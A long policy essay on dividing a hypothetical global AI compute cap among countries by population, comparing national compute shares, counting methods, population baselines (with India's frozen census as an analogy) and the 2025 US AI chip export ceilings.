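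Resale is a more serious problem, because customs records show where a shipment officially went, and somebody may have moved it on. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Anyone relying on the Malaysian records would conclude that most of those servers were still in Malaysia. The Malaysian government can't easily correct the error. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys the chips, and that the country has asked the United States for the importers' names.

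Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The low and high figures are about 1.5 and 8 percent of a world stock of 20 million. This uncertainty matters for China's result but is far too small to affect the result for the United States.

### Winners and losers

The table applies the population formula to twelve places, using rounded population projections for 2026. Using a different year would change some figures slightly. The ratio is a place's share of the world's people divided by its share of the world's compute. If the cap equals the existing stock, the ratio is also the place's allotment divided by its present compute, so places with a ratio below 1 would lose compute and those with a ratio above 1 would gain it.

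| Place | Share of people | Share of compute | Ratio | H100-equivalents under the example cap | Likely result if the cap equals the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 17.8% | Missing | Missing | 3,560,000 | Gains |
| China | 17.0% | About 10% | 1.7 | 3,400,000 | Gains |
| European Union | 5.4% | Missing | Missing | 1,080,000 | Near even, or gains |
| United States | 4.2% | 72% | 0.06 | 840,000 | Loses |
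| Indonesia | 3.5% | Missing | Missing | 690,000 | Probably gains |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | Missing | Missing | 620,000 | Probably gains |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | Missing | Missing | 580,000 | Probably gains |
| Brazil | 2.6% | Missing | Missing | 520,000 | Probably gains |
| Japan | 1.5% | Missing | Missing | 290,000 | Unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.14% | Missing | Missing | 28,000 | Probably loses |
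| Singapore | 0.07% | Missing | Missing | 14,000 | Probably loses |
| Norway | 0.07% | Missing | Missing | 14,000 | Probably loses |

The United States would keep about 6 percent of its compute. With a global stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would drop from about 14.4 million to 840,000. In its list of large computing clusters, Epoch AI puts the planned second phase of one American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.4 million, which is more than the whole country's share.

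For the United States to lose nothing, the cap would have to be about 17 times the existing stock:

72 / 4.2 ≈ 17

For the United States to keep its present compute under this formula, the global cap would have to be about 340 million H100-equivalents. A cap that high would restrict hardly anyone today, so any cap low enough to reduce the world's present use of compute would also reduce that of the United States. If today's compute were divided by population, China's share would rise from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 3.4 million.

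The table omits India's share of compute, but India would almost certainly gain from a division by population. It has 17.8 percent of the world's people, and all the countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 percent of the compute. India would fail to gain only if it already had nearly all of that 18 percent.

The same reasoning is weaker but still useful for countries with smaller populations. Indonesia would gain unless it already had almost a fifth of the compute outside the two leading countries. The threshold is about a sixth each for Pakistan and Nigeria, and about a seventh for Brazil. Probably none of these countries has that much. Japan's threshold is only about a twelfth, which is quite possible for a rich country with a large technology industry.

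The European Union would neither gain nor lose if it had 30 percent of the compute outside the United States and China. That is possible, but a modest gain seems more likely. Germany, France and Japan accounted for little of the compute in Epoch AI's May 2025 data on large clusters. New construction could turn the EU's gain into a loss. The same data include a campus planned in France for 2028 with roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the EU's entire share under the example cap.

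Small countries that host data centres can lose much of their compute. At about 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a 14-megawatt data centre would use up the share of Norway or Singapore. The United Arab Emirates would reach its limit at 28 megawatts, and it plans a 5,000-megawatt campus. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the campus's second phase, planned for 2030, would hold 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as the example cap allows the entire world. These plans date from 2025, and developers may never complete them. If they do, the Emirates would have to give up a larger fraction of its compute than the United States.

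### A cap below the existing stock

The results change if governments set the cap well below the amount of compute in use. Using Epoch AI's data, Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than sixty very large data centres, some still under construction, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 percent of the world's total. That implies a world stock of about 44 million in July 2026, more than twice the example cap.

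The fraction of its present compute that a nation could keep is:

(C / S) × (share of people / share of compute)

If the cap C is 20 million and the existing stock S is 44 million, the first term is about 0.45. The United States would keep less than 3 percent of its current compute, while the countries outside the United States and China could together still use about twice as much as they have now.

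China would then lose from equal shares, because it would have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, if it still had 10 percent of the total, but would be entitled to only 3.4 million. With 10 percent of the compute and 17 percent of the population, it gains only if the cap is more than about 59 percent of the existing stock. A Chinese government that looked only at its own compute would therefore want a cap close to the present stock or above it. If negotiators agreed on 20 million and then took a year to ratify the treaty, growth in the stock during that year could turn China against it. Both members of the Executive Council in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would then stand to lose from equal shares.

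### Counting by location, owner or user

All the results so far assign chips to the country they were shipped to. A treaty could instead assign them to the owner's or user's country.

| Method | United States | China | Main gap in the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destination of chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Resale and smuggling |
| Location of known large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Small or undisclosed clusters |
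| Owner's home country, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips and many smaller owners |
| User's home country | Missing | Missing | Cloud companies' customer records |

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 72 percent that went to the United States covers a different set of chips, because it leaves out the five companies' data centres abroad and includes chips in the United States that belong to others, such as the cloud company CoreWeave. The share owned by all American companies would be higher than 71 percent.

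China's position depends much more on the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of AI compute at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. On that basis, equal shares per person would allow China to use more than three times what it has. Including smuggled chips raises its share to about 8.5 percent under the median estimate and about 13 percent under the highest, but China would still gain from equal shares even at 13 percent.

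China's gain is much smaller in the cluster data. If China had 15 percent of the compute, its ratio would be 1.1, barely above even. The US Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese figures in that data as lower-bound estimates, because coverage is limited and there is little public information about China's computing infrastructure. The American figures are also incomplete, so a full count could raise or lower China's share. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* puts that share at 10.8 percent, using 482 clusters from Epoch AI's records.

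The choice of method would matter most to small host countries. Suppose an American company has 50,000 H100-equivalents in a Norwegian data centre and rents them all to a German carmaker. If the treaty counts by location, Norway is 36,000 over its share of 14,000, which makes it one of the worst losers. If it counts by owner, the chips use up part of the American share, and Norway has 14,000 to spare. If it counts by user, Germany's share covers them, and Norway again has 14,000 to spare.

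Differences of this kind are common in the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, list the positions that countries occupy in AI supply chains, from raw materials to finished services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies hold only one position, but four are located on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither the headquarters of a company nor the location of an activity by itself gives a government control.

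Chip ownership is also not always clear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to companies without strict legal criteria, because some belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors. If a Gulf investment fund paid for half of a data centre in Texas, the treaty would need a rule for dividing its compute between countries.

### Why user figures are hard to produce

The user column is blank because a chip's owner often isn't its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions, for the same reason, that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI credits this compute to the cloud companies. All of these companies are American, so the national total would be the same if Epoch AI credited the tenants instead.

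Compute that Chinese customers rent abroad makes more difference than smuggled chips. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US export controls generally allowed these customers to rent cloud compute outside China, subject to screening and limits on use. The smuggling estimates exclude this compute because the chips stay outside China. Counting compute by user would add it to China's total and make China's gain smaller. It would also lower the totals of the countries that host the chips, so the cap would constrain them less.

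"User" can also mean the person who types the question. If a student in Lagos asks an American chatbot for help with an essay, a treaty could count the compute against Nigeria's share instead of America's. This would reduce the American total considerably, because people all over the world use American models. It would also give governments short of compute a reason to ration their citizens' use of chatbots, which few supporters of equal shares would welcome.

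The United States is unlikely to gain under any version of user accounting. Even if Americans used no compute abroad, the country would break even only if foreigners used about 94 percent of the compute in the United States. If the treaty counts training by American companies as American use, which seems natural, that training alone would probably take more than the remaining 6 percent.

### What the winners would get

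With both the cap and the stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would lose permission to use about 13.6 million. China would gain permission to use 1.4 million more, and the rest of the world about 12.2 million more, which is over three times the 3.6 million it has. The division would not supply the chips themselves.

A country's gain also doesn't measure how poor it was. Every person adds the same amount to their country's share, so the gain per person is largest in countries with no chips, whether rich or poor. If Norway had no AI data centres, it would gain as much per person as Nigeria. Posner and Sunstein criticised population-based formulas for emission permits because they ignore income, and the same criticism applies here.

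Countries could use their new permissions either to obtain chips or to let American companies pay to keep using the chips those companies already have.

Some countries might be unable to obtain chips even if they could afford them. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (November 2026) described suppliers still working out how to comply with new American export controls. Indonesia would be entitled to 690,000 H100-equivalents under the example cap. Unless the treaty also changed American export law, the United States, which has the most to lose from equal shares, could decide whether Indonesia filled its share.

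Leasing the permissions would require no shipments. At the hypothetical rent of $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, Nigeria could earn about $15 billion a year, and American companies would pay more than $350 billion a year to keep using all their chips. Margalioth and Rudich thought that transfers of hundreds of billions of dollars would doom climate negotiations, and these payments would be similarly large.

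The price might be much lower at first. If the cap equals the stock, there are exactly as many permissions as chips. Each is useless without the other, so neither chip owners nor permission holders have an obvious advantage in bargaining. Permission holders would gain bargaining power as factories made more chips, because owners of new and old chips would compete for the same 20 million permissions.

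If the two sides failed to agree on a price, American companies would have to switch off most of their data centres. People in Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia who use models that run there would immediately lose access to them.

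## India's frozen census and the choice of a population baseline

India still divides the seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, among its states by their 1971 populations. The government froze the division in 1976 so that states that lowered their birth rates would not lose power to states that didn't. Before governments could calculate national shares of a global compute cap, they would likewise have to agree on a population baseline: the year, the source of the figures and the definition of who counts.

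### Why India froze its seats

India's constitution requires a new division of seats after every census, and the country made one after those of 1951, 1961 and 1971. Patel (2026), in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*, traces the freeze to 1976, when Indira Gandhi's government, ruling under a state of emergency, amended the constitution to keep each state's share of seats unchanged until after the 2001 census. The next government repealed much of that amendment but kept the freeze.

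Parliament then extended the freeze until the first census after 2026 through *The Constitution (Eighty-fourth Amendment) Act, 2002*. The reasons attached to the Act call the extension a "motivational measure" to help state governments stabilise their populations. A commission later used the 2001 census to redraw constituency boundaries within each state, which evened out constituencies within states but not between them.

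Those differences are now large. *Issues for Consideration* (Surya and Sriram, 2026) calculates how many seats each state would have if India used its 2011 census. The table compares its figures for a house about 50 percent larger than today's with the seats each state would have if every state's total rose by 50 percent.

| State | Seats now | People per seat, 2011 | Seats after a uniform 50% increase | Seats in a house of similar size, by 2011 population |
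| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kerala | 20 | 1.7 million | 30 | 22 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 1.8 million | 58 or 59 | 48 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 2.5 million | 120 | 133 |
| Bihar | 40 | 2.6 million | 60 | 69 |

A vote in Kerala therefore carries more than one and a half times the weight of a vote in Bihar.

### The dispute of 2026

The freeze was going to lapse once India published its next census. That count was due in 2021, but the pandemic delayed it, and according to TaxGuru it will now record the population as of March 1, 2027. In April 2026, Narendra Modi's government tried to end the freeze sooner by proposing to enlarge the Lok Sabha and again allocate seats in proportion to population, using the 2011 census. Some opposition parties feared that the north would gain power at the expense of the south. The bill won 298 votes to 230, short of the 352 it needed.

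The April bill would also have changed who picks the baseline. According to *Which Census?*, a commentary on the bill, the constitution requires the use of the latest published census, and parliament can use another only by amending the constitution. The bill would have let parliament choose a census by ordinary law. Surya and Sriram warn that a government with a simple majority could then have decided when to redistribute seats and which census to use. A compute treaty that left the baseline to its executive body would have the same weakness.

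In November the government returned with a different bill, which gives every state 50 percent more seats and freezes the states' shares until 2051. ABC News' *India's lower house passes landmark legislation to expand Parliament* (2026) reports that the lower house passed it by 363 votes to 166 on December 1. The upper house passed it by 177 to 65 two days later. Home Minister Amit Shah promised during the debate that no southern state would lose seats, as quoted in Abraham's *India's parliament passes bills to expand Lok Sabha, boost women's representation*. At least half of the state legislatures must still approve the expansion, a step that The Express Tribune's *India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map* (2026) describes as a formality.

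A uniform increase in seats, like a higher compute cap, leaves each share unchanged. No state loses a seat, which probably helped the bill to pass. But Bihar will have 60 seats, while its 2011 population would have entitled it to 69. By 2051 the census used to set the shares will be eighty years old. Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) concludes that India has drifted further from "one person, one vote, one value".

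Indira Gandhi's government meant the freeze to last about 25 years, but parliament has voted to extend it twice. Each extension makes the next more likely, because populations keep diverging while the baseline stays fixed, so a later correction would move more seats.

### How India shares its taxes

India now uses a different baseline for sharing tax revenue. Every five years the president appoints a Finance Commission to recommend how to divide part of the central government's tax revenue among the states. For decades the commissions also used the 1971 census. The commission for 2015 to 2020 called this "unfair", according to the Accountability Initiative, because the old figures missed later changes in population. It gave some weight to the 2011 census, and its successors stopped using the 1971 census to measure population. The weights below come from PRS Legislative Research, the Indian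 institute where Surya and Sriram work.

| Criterion | 2015–20 | 2021–26 | 2026–31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population in 1971 | 17.5% | None | None |
| Population in 2011 | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Reward for low population growth | None | 12.5% | 10% |
| Total | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

The total is the same each time, so most of the weight once given to the 1971 census went to the reward. Deccan Herald's *Revisiting India's resource allocation model* describes the reward as an attempt to soften the backlash from states that had curbed their population growth. It may not have been enough, as Paramban (2025) argues in *Revisiting 'Demographic Performance'* that the switch to 2011 still hurt those states disproportionately.

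The purpose of the reward has also changed. For 2021 to 2026 it went to states with low fertility, which a state government could still try to influence. According to PRS Legislative Research, the newest commission instead measures how little a state's population grew between 1971 and 2011. States can't change that growth now, so the criterion compensates them for past restraint but can't encourage more. The commission had little reason to encourage more, since it worried that India was "ageing before it becomes rich", according to The Federal's *16th FC awards*.

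Karnataka and Kerala each gained almost half a percentage point of the shared taxes under the newest formula, while Madhya Pradesh lost half a point. These changes are weak evidence of the population criteria's effect, because the commission also began to reward states for their contribution to national output.

The tax formula seems a better model for compute than the frozen seats. It uses a roughly current population count and rewards slow growth separately, so everyone can see the size of the reward and debate it. A frozen census combines the two, so the size of the reward depends on how far populations happen to diverge.

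### What each baseline year would give

The choice of year affects countries' shares more than Indian states' shares, because national populations are changing at very different rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the populations of India, Nigeria and the United States will keep growing through 2054, and that the population of the Democratic Republic of the Congo will double from its 2024 level by then. The populations of China and South Korea are already shrinking. The table divides the example cap of 20 million H100-equivalents using rounded figures from the same UN series.

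| Country | 1990 population | 2026 population | Projected 2050 population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 4.3 million | 3.4 million | 2.6 million |
| India | 3.3 million | 3.6 million | 3.5 million |
| United States | 940,000 | 840,000 | 790,000 |
| Nigeria | 360,000 | 580,000 | 740,000 |
| DR Congo | 140,000 | 280,000 | 450,000 |
| South Korea | 170,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| World population used | 5.33 billion | 8.30 billion | 9.66 billion |

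India's share hardly moves. The Congolese share more than triples between the 1990 and 2050 columns, and South Korea's falls by almost half.

Using a past year such as 1990, the Kyoto Protocol's starting point for emission cuts, has a great practical advantage because no government can add people to it. A 1990 baseline would reward countries whose populations have grown slowly since then, whatever the reason. China would gain the most. Its share would be 4.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly all the compute it was estimated to have in July 2026, while a 2026 baseline would leave it about a million short of that estimate.

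China could defend a 1990 baseline with the argument that southern Indian states use, because its one-child policy slowed world population growth. But Chinese officials enforced that policy with compulsory abortions and sterilisations, and Indian officials sterilised millions of people during the Emergency, many under coercion. A past baseline would reward governments for low growth regardless of how they achieved it. It would also wrong people in fast-growing countries. Somebody born in Kinshasa in 2000 had no say in how many children other Congolese families had, but would belong to a country with half the share its present population warrants. This is hard to justify if individuals hold the claim to an equal share.

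Freezing the shares at 2026 levels would be fair at first but become less fair over time. By 2050 South Korea would have about 2,750 H100-equivalents per million people and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about 1,300. This more than twofold gap would open in 24 years and would be larger than the one India's freeze opened between Kerala and Bihar in 40 years.

Regular updating would keep shares equal for the people actually alive. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) notes that the UN revises its figures every two years, so the data would be available. Updating rewards growth, whether from births or immigration, and takes compute from countries whose populations shrink, which would repeat Kerala's complaint on a world scale. But the changes would be slow. China would lose about 33,000 H100-equivalents a year between now and 2050, roughly 1 percent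 of its share. If chips last about five years, a country could adjust by not replacing some of them. An update every five years would therefore be easy to adjust to, and it would avoid India's situation, where fifty years of postponed corrections would take effect at once.

Peter Singer, writing about emissions, suggested using a projection of each country's future population, such as the UN's for 2050. A country with many young people will grow for decades even if each couple has only two children, and Singer did not want to penalise it for that. Each country's share would stay fixed, so extra births would not increase it. A country that grew less than projected would have more per person.

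A baseline of projected populations would immediately take almost a quarter of China's 2026 share from people alive now and give it to people elsewhere who have not been born. Projections also change. Telangana Today's *Global population to touch 10.3 billion by 2080, projects UN* reports that the UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier. The further ahead negotiators looked, the more the shares would depend on such guesses, and governments would soon lobby the UN's demographers about fertility rates. The Republic's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* gives a UN projection of 633 million Chinese in 2100, which would reduce China's share to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

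Michael Grubb proposed equal emission rights in 1990 but would have counted only adults, so that a birth brought no extra allowance until the child grew up. Applied to compute, this rule would shift a good deal of the allowance from young countries to old ones. A little over half of Congolese people are under 18, compared with about three in ten people worldwide and about one in eight South Koreans. The Congolese share would fall by a third, to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and South Korea's would rise by almost a quarter, to about 150,000.

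Counting only adults would make sense if a share were like a vote, which children don't have. It makes less sense if governments are supposed to lease their shares and spend the money on public services, since countries with many children have the most schools to pay for. The case for counting only adults therefore depends on whether giving children equal shares would encourage births.

### The incentive to have more children

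One more person raises a country's share by:

C × (P − p) / P²

Here C is the cap, P is the world's population and p is the country's population. The subtraction accounts for the fact that a birth also increases the world population by which the cap is divided. For a small country, the result is almost equal to the ordinary share per person, worth $63 a year at the hypothetical rent of $3 an hour. India would gain only about $52 a year per birth, because its people make up so much of the world's population.

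Suppose a country of ten million has 200,000 births a year and persuades families to have 10 percent more children. After one year it has 20,000 extra people and is entitled to another 48 H100-equivalents, worth $1.3 million a year in rent, or about $63 per extra child. A government in a rich or middle-income country would spend far more than that each year on each child's schooling alone. After ten years of the higher birth rate, the country's share is about 2 percent larger than it would have been.

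In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where average income is several hundred dollars a year, $63 is a noticeable sum. But it would go to the government, so it would encourage parents to have more children only if the government paid them for each child. A treaty could count everyone when setting national shares and still require any cash dividends to go only to adults. This would remove the incentive for parents without taking compute away from countries with young populations.

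Experience also suggests that governments have limited control over births. South Korea has spent heavily for two decades to encourage them, but its fertility rate is still among the lowest in the world. India's freeze has denied Bihar and Uttar Pradesh extra seats for their population growth since 1976, yet both have grown faster than the south. Their governments might have tried harder to raise births if seats had depended on population, but probably few couples would have had more children as a result.

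### Countries without a recent census

Overstating a population costs much less than raising more children. If Nigeria overstated its population by 10 percent, it would immediately gain about 58,000 H100-equivalents, worth $1.5 billion a year at the same rent.

Nigerian politicians already have reasons to inflate their regions' numbers, because parliamentary seats and federal money depend partly on population. The authorities threw out the results of the 1962 and 1973 censuses amid accusations of overcounting, and the country last completed a census in 2006. The Democratic Republic of the Congo last completed one in 1984, when it had about 30 million people. The UN's estimate for 2026 is nearly four times as high, and demographers have had to build it from surveys and assumptions about births, deaths and migration. A 10 percent error in that estimate would change the country's share by about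 28,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the United Arab Emirates' entire share.

These are extreme cases of a common problem. The US Census Bureau says it must correct errors in the data for most countries, and some of the data are several years old. Reputable sources disagree even about countries with good records. The bureau expected 342.6 million people in the United States in July 2026, over six million fewer than the UN series used here. The difference corresponds to about 15,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Norway's share.

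A treaty would therefore have to name one source and accept its mistakes. The UN's population series is the obvious candidate. The 2024 edition covers 237 countries and areas and draws on 1,910 censuses, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. It is safer than each government's own total because UN demographers compare a new census with earlier counts and with birth and death records. But the UN still depends on censuses that governments conduct, and it has never had to defend its estimates against countries with billions of dollars at stake. Outside observers at each census and satellite images of housing would make large frauds harder.

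Withholding part of a country's share until it held a proper census would give its government a strong reason to hold one. But it would also penalise people for their government's neglect, and a country at war might be unable to hold one. The treaty organisation would do better to pay for the census.

### Migrants and refugees

The UN estimates that about 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Their share of the example cap is about 730,000 H100-equivalents, and the treaty would have to specify which governments receive it.

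UN population figures generally count people where they live. This favors the United Arab Emirates, where roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. If the treaty counted citizens instead, the Emirates' share would drop from 28,000 H100-equivalents to about 3,000, and India, which sends many of the workers, would be among the countries that gain. Residence is the better rule if a government holds the share for the people who use its roads and hospitals. But the Emirates could collect rent on the share it receives for Indian builders and spend it all on its own citizens. A treaty that counts residents would need to require that they all benefit, whatever their citizenship.

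The baseline year also matters for refugees. If it predates a war, the government they fled keeps the compute allotted for them, even if that government drove them out. Regular updating moves that compute to the country that took them in. Counting only citizens would be worst for stateless people. Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, about a million of whom live in camps in Bangladesh, so a count of citizens would leave them out of both countries' totals.

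## The US chip ceilings of January 2025, equal per country

In January 2025, during Joe Biden's final days as president, the US Department of Commerce limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The limits did not depend on population, so India and Iceland had the same ceiling. Donald Trump's administration abandoned the limits that May, two days before companies had to start complying.

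The ceilings applied only to exports. They didn't limit compute in the United States or the world's total, so they weren't shares of a global cap. But they assigned a quantity of compute to each country, which makes them a useful comparison with shares based on population.

### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It set exceptions and limits for three groups of countries, usually called tiers. The bureau controls exports for the Commerce Department, and its authority extends to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's chips from Taiwan.

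Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy unlimited chips for use within the group. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and the bureau would normally refuse them any chips. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists China, Russia and Iran in this tier, along with some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The example cap, by contrast, would entitle the Congolese to about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

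The roughly 150 other countries were in Tier 2, and each had a ceiling of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) converts this to 49,901 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $1.25 billion. The ceiling covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028 for more. The bureau would normally approve licences up to the ceiling and refuse them beyond it. Chips that broke or left the country stopped counting towards the ceiling.

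A government could double its ceiling by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policies with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Chips outside the ceiling

The ceiling limited only part of the compute in a country. Any buyer outside Tier 3 could import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these did not count toward the ceiling. Thirty universities and companies ordering that many each would have brought in 51,000 in one year, slightly more than the national ceiling for three years.

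Approved companies had much larger allowances. A company from a Tier 2 country that met strict security standards could install about 100,000 H100-equivalents in a given country during 2025, and its limit would have risen to 270,000 by late 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), these allowances were separate from the national ceiling. Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own allowance, so India could have reached its population share of the example cap if a dozen companies had qualified. But the United States decided who qualified, and Harithas expected companies that relied on Chinese equipment to find approval slow and expensive.

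Approved companies from Tier 1 could build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3, with limits based on their size. They could place no more than 25 percent of their compute outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. This would have made it easier for a Tier 2 country to host an American company's chips than to buy its own.

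### Why every country had the same ceiling

The bureau wanted to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries, and to keep the largest training clusters in places it trusted. It also openly sought to preserve American leadership, and the White House wrote that the rule should ensure "the world's AI runs on American rails". Tier 2 countries could still use the most advanced models over the internet and train their own, somewhat less advanced ones. The bureau set the allowances for approved companies so that their clusters would be about a year behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need.

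An equal ceiling makes some sense for this purpose. Fifty thousand chips can train the same model in Reykjavik as in Mumbai, and smugglers can divert them from either city. There is no obvious reason for a limit on the chips assembled in one place to rise with the local population. The ceiling was therefore closer to a limit on the size of a training run than to a fair share of compute. The bureau described it as a default that would encourage companies to seek approval.

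The result per person was extremely unequal. The table uses rounded 2026 populations and a ceiling of 50,000.

| Country | Population | Ceiling per million people | Total under the example cap, by population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1.48 billion | 34 | 3,560,000 |
| Malaysia | 36 million | 1,400 | 87,000 |
| Switzerland | 8.97 million | 5,600 | 22,000 |
| Iceland | 0.40 million | 125,000 | 960 |

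Under the example cap, every country would have 2,400 H100-equivalents per million people. Per person, the ceilings gave India about one seventieth of that, Switzerland more than twice as much and Iceland about fifty times as much. The two rules allow the same amount of compute for a country of about 21 million people, and roughly two thirds of the world's countries are smaller.

These figures partly reflect the different sizes of the two totals. About 150 countries each had a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents, which adds up to 7.5 million for some 5.1 billion people. If the bureau had divided those 7.5 million among the same countries by population, India would have had about 2.2 million and Iceland about 600. The 17 European Union members in Tier 2, with about 130 million people, had a combined ceiling of 850,000, while India's was 50,000.

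### Equal shares for states or for people

The bureau chose equal ceilings for security reasons, but governments could also defend equal shares per state as fair. The United Nations Charter is based on the sovereign equality of its members, and Tuvalu and India each have one vote in the General Assembly. If states are the parties to a compute treaty and hold its entitlements, a small state can ask why it should accept a smaller share than any other party.

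The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, applies a similar per-country rule to part of what it manages. Most satellite operators get orbital positions by applying first. By the 1980s, developing countries feared that none would be left when they could afford satellites, so governments agreed on a plan that reserves at least one position and a standard amount of bandwidth for each member. A country keeps its allotment even if it has never launched a satellite. The plan ignores population, as the chip ceilings did, but it is meant to protect latecomers rather than the leader's advantage.

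Allocation by country suits orbital positions better than compute, because a satellite needs a whole position whether it serves one million people or a hundred million. Compute can be divided much more finely.

Some uses of compute, however, require a fixed amount regardless of a country's population. Training a model to handle Icelandic well takes more than a thousandth of the compute needed for a language with a thousand times as many speakers. Tuvalu's population share of the example cap would be about 23 H100-equivalents, which would take three and a half years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. This supports giving every country a useful minimum, but not giving every country the same amount.

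A minimum for each country would use little of the cap. Suppose a treaty first gave each of 195 countries 2,000 H100-equivalents and then divided the rest by population. The minimums would take 390,000, about 2 percent of the example cap. Tuvalu could complete the same run in about two weeks, and India's share would fall from 3.56 million to 3.49 million. The European Parliament uses a similar compromise, in which small countries have more seats per person than large ones but fewer seats overall.

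Fully equal shares per state are much harder to defend. Sovereign equality concerns legal standing, and nobody infers from it that states should have equal territory or equal oil. The rule also makes a person's share depend on where borders are. Yugoslavia would have had one ceiling, but the six UN members that replaced it would have had six, with no more people. An Icelander's share would be more than 3,000 times an Indian's, and they can't be entitled to such unequal amounts if individuals hold the claim to compute, as the arguments from common resources and joint contribution suppose.

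The case for dividing by population is therefore stronger if governments hold entitlements on behalf of their people than if the treaty is a bargain between governments, each of which can refuse to sign. Such a bargain favors dividing by state, but it probably wouldn't produce equal shares per state either, because India's consent matters far more than Tuvalu's.

### Objections and withdrawal

Governments in Tier 2 objected mainly to being placed in that tier. Poland and the three Baltic states strongly supported American security policy, yet they had the same ceiling as Yemen, as did Israel, Switzerland and Singapore. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits.

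Harithas expected the rule to hurt Malaysia most, because developers there planned to expand data centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. Harithas ranked India next, with around 3,000 megawatts planned. Defenders of the rule argued that few Tier 2 countries were serious contenders in AI. Harithas replied that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

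Some countries would have gained from the new rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip. The rule would have let them make small purchases without one and given their countries a published ceiling.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and warned that it would weaken American competitiveness. The cloud company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it over the 7 percent limit. One of its executives attacked the rule in a series of blog posts. Both companies stood to lose business, so their complaints are weak evidence about the rule's effect on security.

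The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the new administration's two main reasons for withdrawing the rule: it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau's promise of a "much simpler rule". Neither statement mentions that the formula disadvantaged populous countries.

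### What governs exports in late 2026

The May 2025 announcement stopped enforcement of the rule but did not repeal it. The Commerce Department sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed most of the framework and contains no general ceiling per country.

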